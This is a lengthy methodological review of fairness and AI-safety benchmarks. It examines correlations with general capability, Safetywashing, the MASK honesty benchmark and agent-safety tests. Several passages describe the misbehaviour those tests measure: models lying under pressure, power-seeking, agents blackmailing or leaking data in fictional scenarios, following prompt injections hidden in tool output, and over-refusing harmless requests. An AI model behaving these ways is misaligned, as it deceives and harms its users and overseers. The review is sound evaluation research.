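Suppose r is 0.5, and the standard deviations are 0.20 for the representative and 0.02 for the other metric. According to the lemma, reducing the first by 0.10 will reduce the second by at least 0.05. The regression line predicts a reduction of only 0.005.

The lemma can fail even when the standard deviations are equal, because a regression line describes averages. Suppose both are 0.10 and the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution. If two random models differ by 0.10 on the representative, the model with the better score will have the worse score on the other metric about a third of the time. A mitigation method may do better or worse than this, because it changes a model deliberately instead of picking another from the sample. A high correlation is therefore some reason to hope that both metrics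 will improve, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

Their second lemma, that a stricter τ never reduces the number of representatives, is also false for this procedure. A counterexample has six metrics. A and B correlate at 0.5, two others each correlate at 0.7 with A, another two each correlate at 0.7 with B, and all other correlations are below 0.4. At τ = 0.55, A and B can represent all six. At τ = 0.45, choosing A puts B in A's group, so B can't represent the two metrics that correlate with it at 0.7, and each needs its own representative. Every order of choosing gives at least three representatives.

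### Do the groups replicate?

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) partly replicated one of Majumder and colleagues' clusters. They applied eight methods for reducing bias to 32 prediction tasks and recorded the changes in the gap in selection rates, the gap in true positive rates, and the average of the gaps in true positive and false positive rates. Across the 256 combinations of method and task, changes in the three measures were positively correlated.

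Chen and colleagues take this agreement with earlier studies as a sign that their analysis is reliable. But the metrics are calculated from some of the same quantities, so some positive correlation was likely anyway. If changes in the true positive and false positive gaps were unrelated and equally variable, each would have a correlation of 0.71 with their average, before taking absolute values. The bias-reduction methods also tended to work in the same way. They significantly raised the disadvantaged group's selection rate in 164 of the 256 cases, its true positive rate in 142 and its false positive rate in 156. Approving more people from that group tends to narrow the gaps in all three rates.

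Replication is also weaker than it looks because researchers reuse the same few datasets, so agreement between studies could reflect features of those datasets. Chen et al. and Anahideh et al. both used census income records, COMPAS, German credit and a Portuguese bank's marketing data. Both Majumder et al. and Verma and Rubin also used the German credit data, which has only 1,000 records.

Recommender systems are a more distant comparison. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) ranked models by several fairness measures and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two measures order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. τ was between 0.71 and 1 on a music dataset and between 0.81 and 1 on a film dataset, except for one measure that scored 0.43 to 0.71 on the music data. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.71 means that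 two measures agree on about 86% of pairs. Corrected versions of the measures always had a correlation of 1 with the originals, so the corrections didn't change how the models ranked, though they may make the scores easier to interpret.

Another part of Majumder and colleagues' grouping didn't carry over to Twitter. They found that inequality indices, which ignore demographic groups, belong to a separate cluster from metrics of gaps between groups. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (2024) tracked both kinds of metric daily through 2021, and nearly all the correlations were positive and significant, some as high as 0.78. The results may differ because this study compared days on one platform instead of different models. An event that concentrated attention on a few accounts could raise both kinds of metric on the same day.

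*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) concludes the opposite, that fairness metrics strongly disagree, but the evidence is poor. The experiment tested face recognition on groups defined by the first letter of people's names. The first four columns below show example results from the paper, and the last column shows what accuracy could be, given the two error rates.

| Group | False positive rate | False negative rate | Reported accuracy | Possible accuracy |
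|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.95–0.97 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.94–0.96 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.92–0.95 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.90–0.94 |

A group's overall error rate is a weighted average of its false positive and false negative rates, so it must lie between them. The reported accuracies all imply error rates outside that range, so none of them is possible.

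The three metrics also rank the groups in the same order, with A best and D worst. But Alsayed reports a "Fairness Disagreement Index" (0 means perfect agreement) of 1.10 to 1.14 at other decision cutoffs. The index is probably this high because high accuracy is good and high error rates are bad, and the formula doesn't reverse either one to match the other. For the three metrics in the table, the formula gives about 0.91, but it gives 0.02 if you reverse accuracy first.

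None of these studies reran all 26 metrics on new datasets. There is fairly good evidence that gaps between groups tend to correlate across metrics, at least when the metrics share parts of a confusion table, but the exact list of seven clusters comes from only one study.

### Bias metrics for language models

Most of the metrics above use the same predictions, which makes their results more likely to agree. Bias tests for language models usually have their own prompts and scoring rules, and their results agree much less. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) ran ten tests of model outputs on the same ten frontier models. The tests found bias but ranked the models differently.

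Noise could explain some of this, since unreliable tests correlate weakly even when they measure the same bias. With ten models, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.86, so a single pair of tests is weak evidence. The study analyzes the tests' reliability. Its ten tests give 45 pairs to compare, but all the pairs depend on the same ten models.

Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, show how such disagreements can arise. They tested five models for bias about nationality and gender in three ways: accuracy on BBQ, ratings by a judge model, and differences in the sentiment of replies when only the group in the prompt changed. On nationality, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ but second with the judge and third on sentiment. The model often called questions unanswerable, which BBQ counts as wrong when the passage supplies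 an answer. BBQ therefore penalized caution, which the other two methods tended to reward.

A cutoff caused a problem here too. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, one model replied "They are competitive", and the judge gave it 7 out of 10. Another model listed historical, social and cultural factors and got 5. The cutoff was 6, so only the longer and more careful answer counted as biased. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, was also one of the five models under test. Berrayana and colleagues compared the rankings by eye and calculated no correlations, so their study is more useful for explaining why the methods disagree than for measuring how much.

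Tests of what a model associates with a group may also fail to predict what it does. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, for example, check whether a model prefers stereotypical sentences to less stereotypical ones. Although the two benchmarks are similar, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) compared them because of doubts that either captures all of gender stereotyping. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found that measures of association did not reliably predict biased decisions. It also describes a 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models, which found no consistent correlation across settings between bias inside the models and bias in applications.

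*Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap when testing social bias in a Nepali context. It compared how much models agreed with stereotypes when asked directly to how often they produced them when completing text, and the correlation was consistently weak and often negative. The paper also validates its agreement score by showing that it correlates strongly with models' agreement with stereotypical statements. But the score is calculated partly from that agreement, so the correlation is at least partly a result of the calculation. The weak correlation between the two behaviors, which were measured separately, is much better evidence about bias.

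With confusion-table metrics, the usual risk is counting one difference several times. With language models, it is more often the jingle fallacy, which is assuming that tests measure the same thing because they share a name. A developer can lower a model's "bias" on one test without changing the behavior that another test measures. Choosing tests that correlate would make the results more consistent, but *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (2024) warns that correlated metrics can all measure the wrong thing.

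## Do safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability?

A safety benchmark can also duplicate a test from outside the safety suite. Models that know more and reason better score higher on most tests, possibly including tests of honesty or ethics. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how often this happens. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress, for example when a developer trains a larger model and advertises its higher "truthfulness" score.

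### Extracting a capability score

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They rescaled each benchmark to have mean 0 and variance 1. A model's capability score is a weighted sum of its 12 rescaled scores:

capability = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Principal component analysis finds the weights that make this sum vary most across the models, provided the squared weights add up to 1. The resulting sum is the first principal component. Benchmarks that correlate strongly with the others get larger weights.

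This component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the 12 benchmarks. The figure sounds like evidence for a single underlying ability, but it mostly restates how strongly the benchmarks correlate. If k benchmarks all correlate at r with each other, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k

The average correlation between the capability benchmarks was 0.675, which gives (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12 ≈ 0.70.

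Ren and colleagues then computed the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark oriented so that a higher score means a safer model. They treated correlations below 0.40 as low. For comparison, they note that math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 0.815.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
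|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, clear passages | Answering correctly when the passage gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
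| CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotypical sentences | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting them | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous passages | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. The two halves of BBQ, one with ambiguous passages and one with clear ones, gave very different results. Ren and colleagues note that BBQ's creators present the clear passages as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, but that developers such as Google DeepMind have used the clear passages as a safety metric.

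WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and a model scores as safer the more it gets wrong. Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, since a developer can't raise the safety score by making a model more capable. But for these 26 models, WMDP was about as redundant as QuALITY, because a correlation of −0.88 with general capability predicts a ranking as well as one of +0.88. WMDP becomes more informative when developers remove dangerous knowledge from some models and leave their other abilities intact.

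The results for MACHIAVELLI, which tests whether models seek power and behave unethically in text adventure games, are unreliable because their signs differ between two versions of the paper by Ren and colleagues. The results table in the longer version gives correlations with capability of −0.46, −0.50 and −0.53 for the benchmark's three scores. In the conference version, the correlations are +0.46, +0.48 and +0.55, and Ren and colleagues conclude that power-seeking decreases with scale. The sizes are so similar that the scoring was probably reversed in one version.

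### A calibration metric that contains accuracy

In one case, Ren and colleagues could trace the correlation to a formula. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong). If P is the model's actual accuracy at confidence c, the Brier score splits into two parts:

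Brier score = average of (P − c)² + average of P(1 − P)

Only part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. The more accurate model therefore appears better calibrated.

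Across chat models, Brier scores on MMLU had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. RMS calibration error, the square root of the Brier score's calibration component, had a correlation of only 0.20. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, its correlation with accuracy was higher, at 0.48. RMS calibration error is still the better metric for comparing calibration across models.

### What Ren and colleagues recommend

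Ren and colleagues want designers of new safety benchmarks to report how strongly scores correlate with capability and to look for safety properties that capability doesn't already predict. They also ask developers not to claim better safety unless safety has improved more than capability gains would explain.

The conference version adds that new safety methods should *raise* the correlation. The two pieces of advice are compatible because they apply to different stages. Researchers should first choose problems that scaling alone doesn't solve, then find training methods that make safety improve along with capability. Once a method does that reliably, they can move on to another problem.

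### The history of development as a confounder

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarized the work on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called shash42 objected to the method. Newer models tend to be more capable, and they have probably also had more safety training. A correlation across models could therefore describe how AI has developed, and reveal little about the benchmark. If developers start removing weapons knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation could become positive without any change to its questions. An author could also lower a benchmark's correlation by testing more models that have had special safety training.

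Co-author adamk largely agreed. He replied that the correlations don't show causation, depend on the models tested, and may not persist in more capable models. He considers the method most meaningful within a class of models trained in similar ways, or even within one family. He still defends correlations as a practical starting point for judging which safety problems will remain as models grow.

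Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which have not yet had chat training, and the results provide some evidence on this objection. TruthfulQA and ETHICS both had correlations of 0.70 with capability among base models, so later safety training can't be the main reason for their high correlations among chat models. For human-written jailbreaks, however, the correlation was −0.79 among base models and −0.31 among chat models, so training made a large difference, as the objection predicts.

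The chat panel also includes eight Qwen-1.5 models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters, which cover about 80% of the panel's range of capability scores. Much of the variation in capability therefore comes from size within one family rather than from years of progress in safety training. Correlations within that family would be a cleaner test, but eight models are very few.

Later work on capability benchmarks supports the worry about confounding. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed the scores of 96 model configurations from a leaderboard in July 2026 on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and professional work. The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. In a related factor analysis, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. When Zhu removed the part of each benchmark's scores that release date could predict, the factor's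 share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

The size of that drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to +33 percentage points. The adjustment also removes real progress, since later models are better partly because developers learned how to train them. Zhu recommends comparing models from the same release window. That would suit safety benchmarks too, because models released within a few months of each other are more likely to have had similar safety training. Model size may also explain the dominant factor, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) proposes modelling it separately from capability.

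Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that models become more aligned on several measures as they become more capable. This could be because capability itself improves alignment, or because developers have become better at safety training.

### A property can improve with capability and still matter

If larger models give fewer false answers to medical questions, their users are safer, no matter how strongly a benchmark of such answers correlates with MMLU. A hospital choosing between two models would still want to see their scores on that benchmark.

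In the conference version of their paper, Ren and colleagues write that if a meaningful safety metric correlates strongly with capability, "this is a good outcome", because scaling may solve much of the problem. They still consider such properties worth measuring, and say that their aim is to direct research effort. This position is reasonable, but it makes the correlation less damaging to the benchmarks than the word "safetywashing" suggests, since a benchmark that is a poor target for safety research can still be a useful test for a buyer.

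A correlation of 0.81 with general capability can't settle whether a benchmark like TruthfulQA measures a safety property that improves with capability, or only capability itself. To find out, researchers need a second measure of the same property that a model can't pass through knowledge alone.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a benchmark for honesty. They put a model under pressure to say something false, for instance by asking it to write a misleading press statement. They then ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms to find out what it believes. They count the statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not that belief is true. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60), so a test of factual accuracy is a poor substitute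 for a test of honesty.

Part of the −0.60 may come from the scoring. The honesty score is one minus the share of all questions on which the model lies, and a model can be counted as lying only on questions where it has a consistent belief. Suppose two models each lie on half of the questions where they have a belief. If the weaker model has beliefs on 60% of questions and the stronger one on 90%, their honesty scores are 0.70 and 0.55. Dividing the number of lies by the number of questions on which the model has a belief would remove this effect.

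### Four benchmarks for agents

AI agents use tools to carry out tasks, so they can cause harm through their actions as well as their text. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how agent safety benchmarks rank models and found no evidence of agreement. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.10. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed with a larger audit of four benchmarks, using up to 22 models from nine developers, all from 2024 and 2025.

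| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Models with usable scores |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Recognize unsafe behavior in records of other agents' actions | 21 |
| InjecAgent | Ignore malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Not complete harmful tasks with several steps | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Ignore hidden instructions while doing useful work | 5 |

Wang and colleagues also gave the models MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and averaged the standardized scores to measure capability. They drew no conclusion from the five models with AgentDojo scores.

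R-Judge's headline metric has a problem that has nothing to do with capability. With "unsafe" as the positive label, F1 combines precision with recall, which is another name for the true positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model labels every record "unsafe", its recall is 1 and its precision is p, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). R-Judge has 301 unsafe records out of 571, which gives p = 0.527 and F1 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, even though they could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

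Wang and colleagues therefore also report specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labels harmless, and balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. On these metrics, always answering "unsafe" scores 0 and 0.5. Here are four of the models:

| Model | R-Judge specificity | R-Judge balanced accuracy | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
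| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B labels almost everything unsafe, including 96% of harmless records, while o3-mini wrongly flags only 3% of harmless records. Yet their F1 scores are nearly the same. Llama's is about 0.70, calculated from its specificity and balanced accuracy, and o3-mini's is 0.702.

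The choice of metric also changes how closely R-Judge appears to track capability. These are the correlations across 20 models:

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Recall | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Specificity | +0.16 | +0.07 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each formula counts. F1 and balanced accuracy both rise when a model finds more unsafe records, while specificity depends only on the harmless ones. A model can get perfect specificity with no skill by calling everything harmless. Balanced accuracy correlates more strongly with MMLU than either recall or specificity does, probably because a general tendency to answer "unsafe" raises recall and lowers specificity, so averaging the two mostly cancels its effect. The average then mainly reflects how well a model tells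 unsafe records from harmless ones, which more capable models tend to do better. A low correlation with capability is therefore not a good enough reason to prefer specificity.

### The benchmarks disagree, but a trade-off disappears

Eighteen models had scores on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and the three benchmarks ranked them quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest on AgentHarm but had the lowest specificity on R-Judge. A developer who replaced one benchmark with another could easily choose a different model.

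Random error in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the disagreement between benchmarks. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items in half, the two halves ranked models very similarly, with corrected correlations of at least 0.96. The benchmarks test different behaviors, so their disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may inflate weak models' safety scores.

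Two early correlations shrank as Wang and colleagues tested more models. Among the first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models better at recognizing harmless behavior were worse at avoiding harm. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation between specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 with nine models to 0.16 with 20.

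### Partial correlation

Ren and colleagues asked how much of a safety score capability can predict. Wang and colleagues also used partial correlation to test whether the rest of the score predicts anything. They rank the models on the safety benchmark, on some outcome and on capability. They then fit one straight line that predicts safety rank from capability rank, and another that predicts outcome rank from capability rank. Each model's two residuals show how much safer it is, and how much better it does on the outcome, than its capability predicts. The partial correlation is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of residuals.

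The textbook version has a simple formula, which usually gives similar results:

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

If a safety score and an outcome correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at 0.70 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.60 − 0.49)/0.51 ≈ 0.22. Capability could account for most of the original correlation.

The adjustment is only as good as the measure of capability. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and scientific reasoning, but not planning or tool use. Suppose x and y have nothing in common except capability, and each correlates with it at 0.70. They then correlate with each other at 0.49, and adjusting for a perfect measure of capability would reduce this to 0. If the measure correlates with true capability at only 0.80, a partial correlation of about 0.26 remains.

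Wang and colleagues used three outcomes: success on 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, how often models avoided blackmail or leaking information in fictional scenarios, and safety on 50 forbidden requests, each tried with three published jailbreaks. The top row below gives ordinary correlations, and the other rows give partial correlations adjusted for capability.

| | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
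|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| AgentHarm safety | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |
| InjecAgent robustness | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |

### What a null result leaves open

None of the safety scores had a detectable association with task success after the adjustment. This is only weak evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that the safety tests measure more than how well an agent does its job. With 18 models, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value is about 0.62. If the true value were 0.4, Wang and colleagues would miss it about two times in three.

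The intervals are therefore wide. AgentHarm's partial correlation with task success could plausibly be anywhere from −0.79 to +0.23. At the lower end, models that look safe on AgentHarm would be much worse at ordinary tasks than their knowledge suggests, and at the upper end they would be slightly better. For this reason, Wang and colleagues say the result doesn't establish discriminant validity.

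### AgentHarm and jailbreaks

AgentHarm scores correlate with resistance to jailbreaks at +0.72, the only clear association in the table. The estimate is based on 19 models and has a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97, calculated by resampling developers. Capability correlated with the same outcome at only +0.08, so AgentHarm apparently measures something that MMLU and GPQA do not.

The two tests probably correlate beyond general capability because both score willingness to help with harmful requests. Wang and colleagues therefore treat the result as convergent evidence about harmful compliance, not about safety in general. Both tests also use OpenAI models as graders, which could raise the correlation. To check, Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate graded by Google's Gemini, and the partial correlation fell only to +0.67. A tendency to refuse everything doesn't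 seem to explain the correlation either, as AgentHarm safety scores had almost no correlation with refusing harmless requests (−0.01 across 17 models).

Missing data is a bigger problem, because two models had no usable AgentHarm result. The partial correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78 whatever scores Wang and colleagues assigned to them, but its interval would include zero if both had scored 0.90.

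### More models and more developers

Wang and colleagues later expanded the panel to 41 models from 12 developers, but only for capability, resisting jailbreaks, and avoiding blackmail and leaks. Capability's correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, and its correlation with resisting jailbreaks rose from +0.08 to +0.34. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

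The expanded panel also allows the comparison within model families that adamk recommended. Among OpenAI's eight models, the more capable ones tended to be better at avoiding blackmail and leaks (+0.59), but among Qwen's five they tended to be worse (−0.90). With so few models per developer, each figure is very rough. Three models with similar capability scores, o3-mini, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V3, avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of decisions. General capability does not easily explain differences this large, and they fit shash42's suspicion that the correlations depend heavily on how developers happened to train the models in the panel.

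## Do benchmarks group by the concept they name or by how they are scored?

Two benchmarks can rank models alike because both depend on general capability, or because they use the same type of question or grader. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks to test whether benchmarks for the same concept agree more with each other than with other benchmarks. A multitrait-multimethod matrix requires measuring every concept by every method, which existing benchmarks don't do, so the researchers adapted the idea to compare whole groups of benchmarks.

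They noted what each benchmark's authors say it measures and grouped similar descriptions under one label. For example, a "content safety" dataset and a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" both became "safety detection". This gave four capability labels (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization) and seven safety labels (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behavior). Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Some labels are debatable. For example, TruthfulQA counts as a knowledge benchmark here, although Ren and colleagues treated it as a safety benchmark.

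Desai and colleagues then dropped eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the score range. On the other four, models lost marks for the format of their answers. The prompt for one of these, bAbI, specified a one-word answer, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed a two-step route such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

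The researchers computed the Spearman correlation between every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks. Models from one family tend to score alike, so five Gemma models provide less information than five unrelated models. To account for this, the researchers calculated confidence intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole families at random, with replacement, and recalculates the correlations.

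### One latent trait or two?

Desai and colleagues also analyzed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items. They assumed that each model has a latent trait θ, an unobserved quantity that explains its passes and failures, and that each item has a difficulty b:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A model with θ = 1 would pass an item of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and an item of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted one version that gives each model the same θ on both and another that gives it a separate θ for each. They held back 20% of the answers and compared how well the two versions predicted them, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. If separate traits barely raise the AUC, one trait describes both benchmarks about as well as two.

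| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Two with the same capability label | 0.012 |
| One ethics, one capability | 0.012 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One unsafe behavior, one capability | 0.016 |
| Two with the same safety label | 0.032 |

The published intervals around these figures are very narrow, but they come from resampling items, not models. So they don't measure how much the gains would change with a different model panel.

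### Weak safety labels and indistinct capability labels

Benchmarks that share a safety label often correlate weakly with each other. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than for benchmarks that share a capability label, and many pairs of refusal, safety detection or bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. This gap was 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 newer ones, so weak old models don't explain it.

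These low correlations may partly reflect the loose definitions that Bean and colleagues found in many benchmark papers. One of the two privacy benchmarks checks whether a model judges the sensitivity of information as people do, and the other checks whether it leaks email addresses. Desai and colleagues compare concepts like privacy to the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs that need not correlate. A developer still can't substitute one privacy benchmark for the other.

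Apart from summarization, benchmarks for different capabilities correlated as strongly, on average, as benchmarks for the same capability. Separate traits were slightly less necessary for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. Reasoning and knowledge scores are therefore not distinguishable on this panel, though they might be among models of similar size and age.

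Ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than among themselves. The effect looks small in the study's robustness checks, which compare each group's correlations with capability benchmarks to its correlations with benchmarks for other safety concepts. Ignoring signs, the difference averaged only 0.04 across the four groups.

Correlations with capability were strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. The unsafe-behavior group includes WMDP, on which wrong answers count as safe. Desai and colleagues scored refusals as wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of the 1,000 questions. Its WMDP score therefore doesn't distinguish refusing to answer from not knowing the answer.

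### Bias benchmarks group by design

Several bias benchmarks report separate scores for gender and race, so researchers can check whether scores depend more on the type of bias or on the benchmark. If "gender bias" were a single property, BBQ's gender score should agree more closely with another benchmark's gender score than with BBQ's race score.

Desai and colleagues found the reverse. The average correlation between scores from the same benchmark for different groups was 0.72 higher than between scores from different benchmarks for the same group. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the average for different benchmarks and the same group was at most 0.28.

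This is good evidence that a benchmark's design matters more than the demographic group it covers. The shared part may still reflect a real trait, since a model that draws unsupported conclusions about women on BBQ may do the same about racial minorities.

### How the partial Mantel test works

Desai and colleagues next compared the effects of concept and score format across reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free responses with an exact-match score, and free responses with an LLM judge. They then fitted a regression to the correlations r between pairs of benchmarks:

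r = a + β_concept × (concept similarity) + β_format × (format similarity)

In the simplest version, each similarity is 1 if the two benchmarks match and 0 if they don't. β_format is then the extra correlation associated with a shared format, with concept similarity held constant.

An ordinary significance test would be misleading here because the pairs of benchmarks aren't independent. The three labels cover 20 benchmarks, which make 190 pairs, and each benchmark appears in 19 of them, so one odd benchmark can distort 19 correlations. A Mantel test handles this by shuffling benchmarks instead of pairs. The analyst randomly reassigns the benchmarks' names in the correlation table, giving each row and its matching column the same new name, and repeats the calculation thousands of times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a result at least as large as the real one. A partial Mantel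 test also controls for another similarity, such as concept when testing format.

| How the researchers coded format | Shared concept | Shared format |
|---|---|---|
| Three formats | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| LLM judge or not | −0.058 | 0.526 |

With three formats, both coefficients were significant, but format had twice the effect of concept. With only two categories, the concept effect disappeared. Desai and colleagues conclude that using an LLM judge predicts similarity between benchmarks better than sharing a concept does.

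The p-values may be too small. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, simulated unrelated variables at sites on a map, where neighboring sites had similar values. Tests at the 5% level should give false alarms 5% of the time, but with strong spatial structure the rate was between 25% and 40%, and reached 55% with 200 sites. Shuffling breaks not only any link between the two variables but also the similarity between neighbors. The shuffled results then vary less than results from real unrelated variables would, so an ordinary coincidence looks significant. Controlling for distance with a partial Mantel test didn't fix this.

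Some benchmarks are also closely related to each other. The refusal group, for instance, includes XSafety in English and in three other languages. These relationships affect the p-values but not the coefficients.

### Judge or refusal?

A more serious problem is that format and concept almost coincide in these data. Here are the 20 benchmarks, counted from the study's list of scoring methods:

| Concept | LLM judge | Other format |
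|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 9 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 8 |
| Comprehension | 0 | 2 |

The benchmarks that use an LLM judge are therefore nearly the same ones that test refusal. The exception is SGBench-mcq, a multiple-choice test in the refusal group, and the result depends heavily on this one benchmark.

Whether the regression shows a concept effect can depend on a single benchmark, SGBench-mcq. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.5 if both test refusal or both test a capability, and at 0 otherwise. If SGBench-mcq correlates with the others as a refusal benchmark would, the regression with two format categories gives coefficients of 0.29 for concept and 0.22 for format. If it correlates as a capability benchmark would, the coefficients are 0 for concept and 0.5 for format, which are close to the published values.

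SGBench-mcq ranks models somewhat like a reasoning test does, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.50 with two reasoning benchmarks. But assuming that the benchmarks in each of these two pairs measure separate traits improved predictions of individual answers by 0.035 and 0.030, more than for a typical pair of one safety and one capability benchmark. Picking the safer of two options may be a different ability from refusing a harmful request, in which case the low agreement with other refusal benchmarks isn't purely a method effect.

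*Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity* (2024) describes an alternative to shuffling that leaves out one object at a time. Using it here would show the dependence on SGBench-mcq, because without that benchmark every refusal test uses a judge and no other test does. Benchmarks that share a judge don't always agree. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks both use judges, but their average correlation is −0.42.

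### The relabelling test

To check whether a particular benchmark has the wrong label, Desai and colleagues compare its average correlation with two groups, ignoring signs:

relabelling statistic = mean |ρ| with the proposed group − mean |ρ| with the rest of its current group

A positive value favors the new label.

| Benchmark | Current label | Proposed label | Statistic | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
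| BBQ-accuracy | Bias | Reasoning | 0.15 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
| DecodingTrust-Fair | Bias | Knowledge | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| OR-Bench | Over-refusal | Reasoning, knowledge or comprehension | −0.62 to −0.52 | Entirely below 0 |

OR-Bench clearly keeps its label, so the test doesn't simply relabel every safety benchmark as a capability benchmark.

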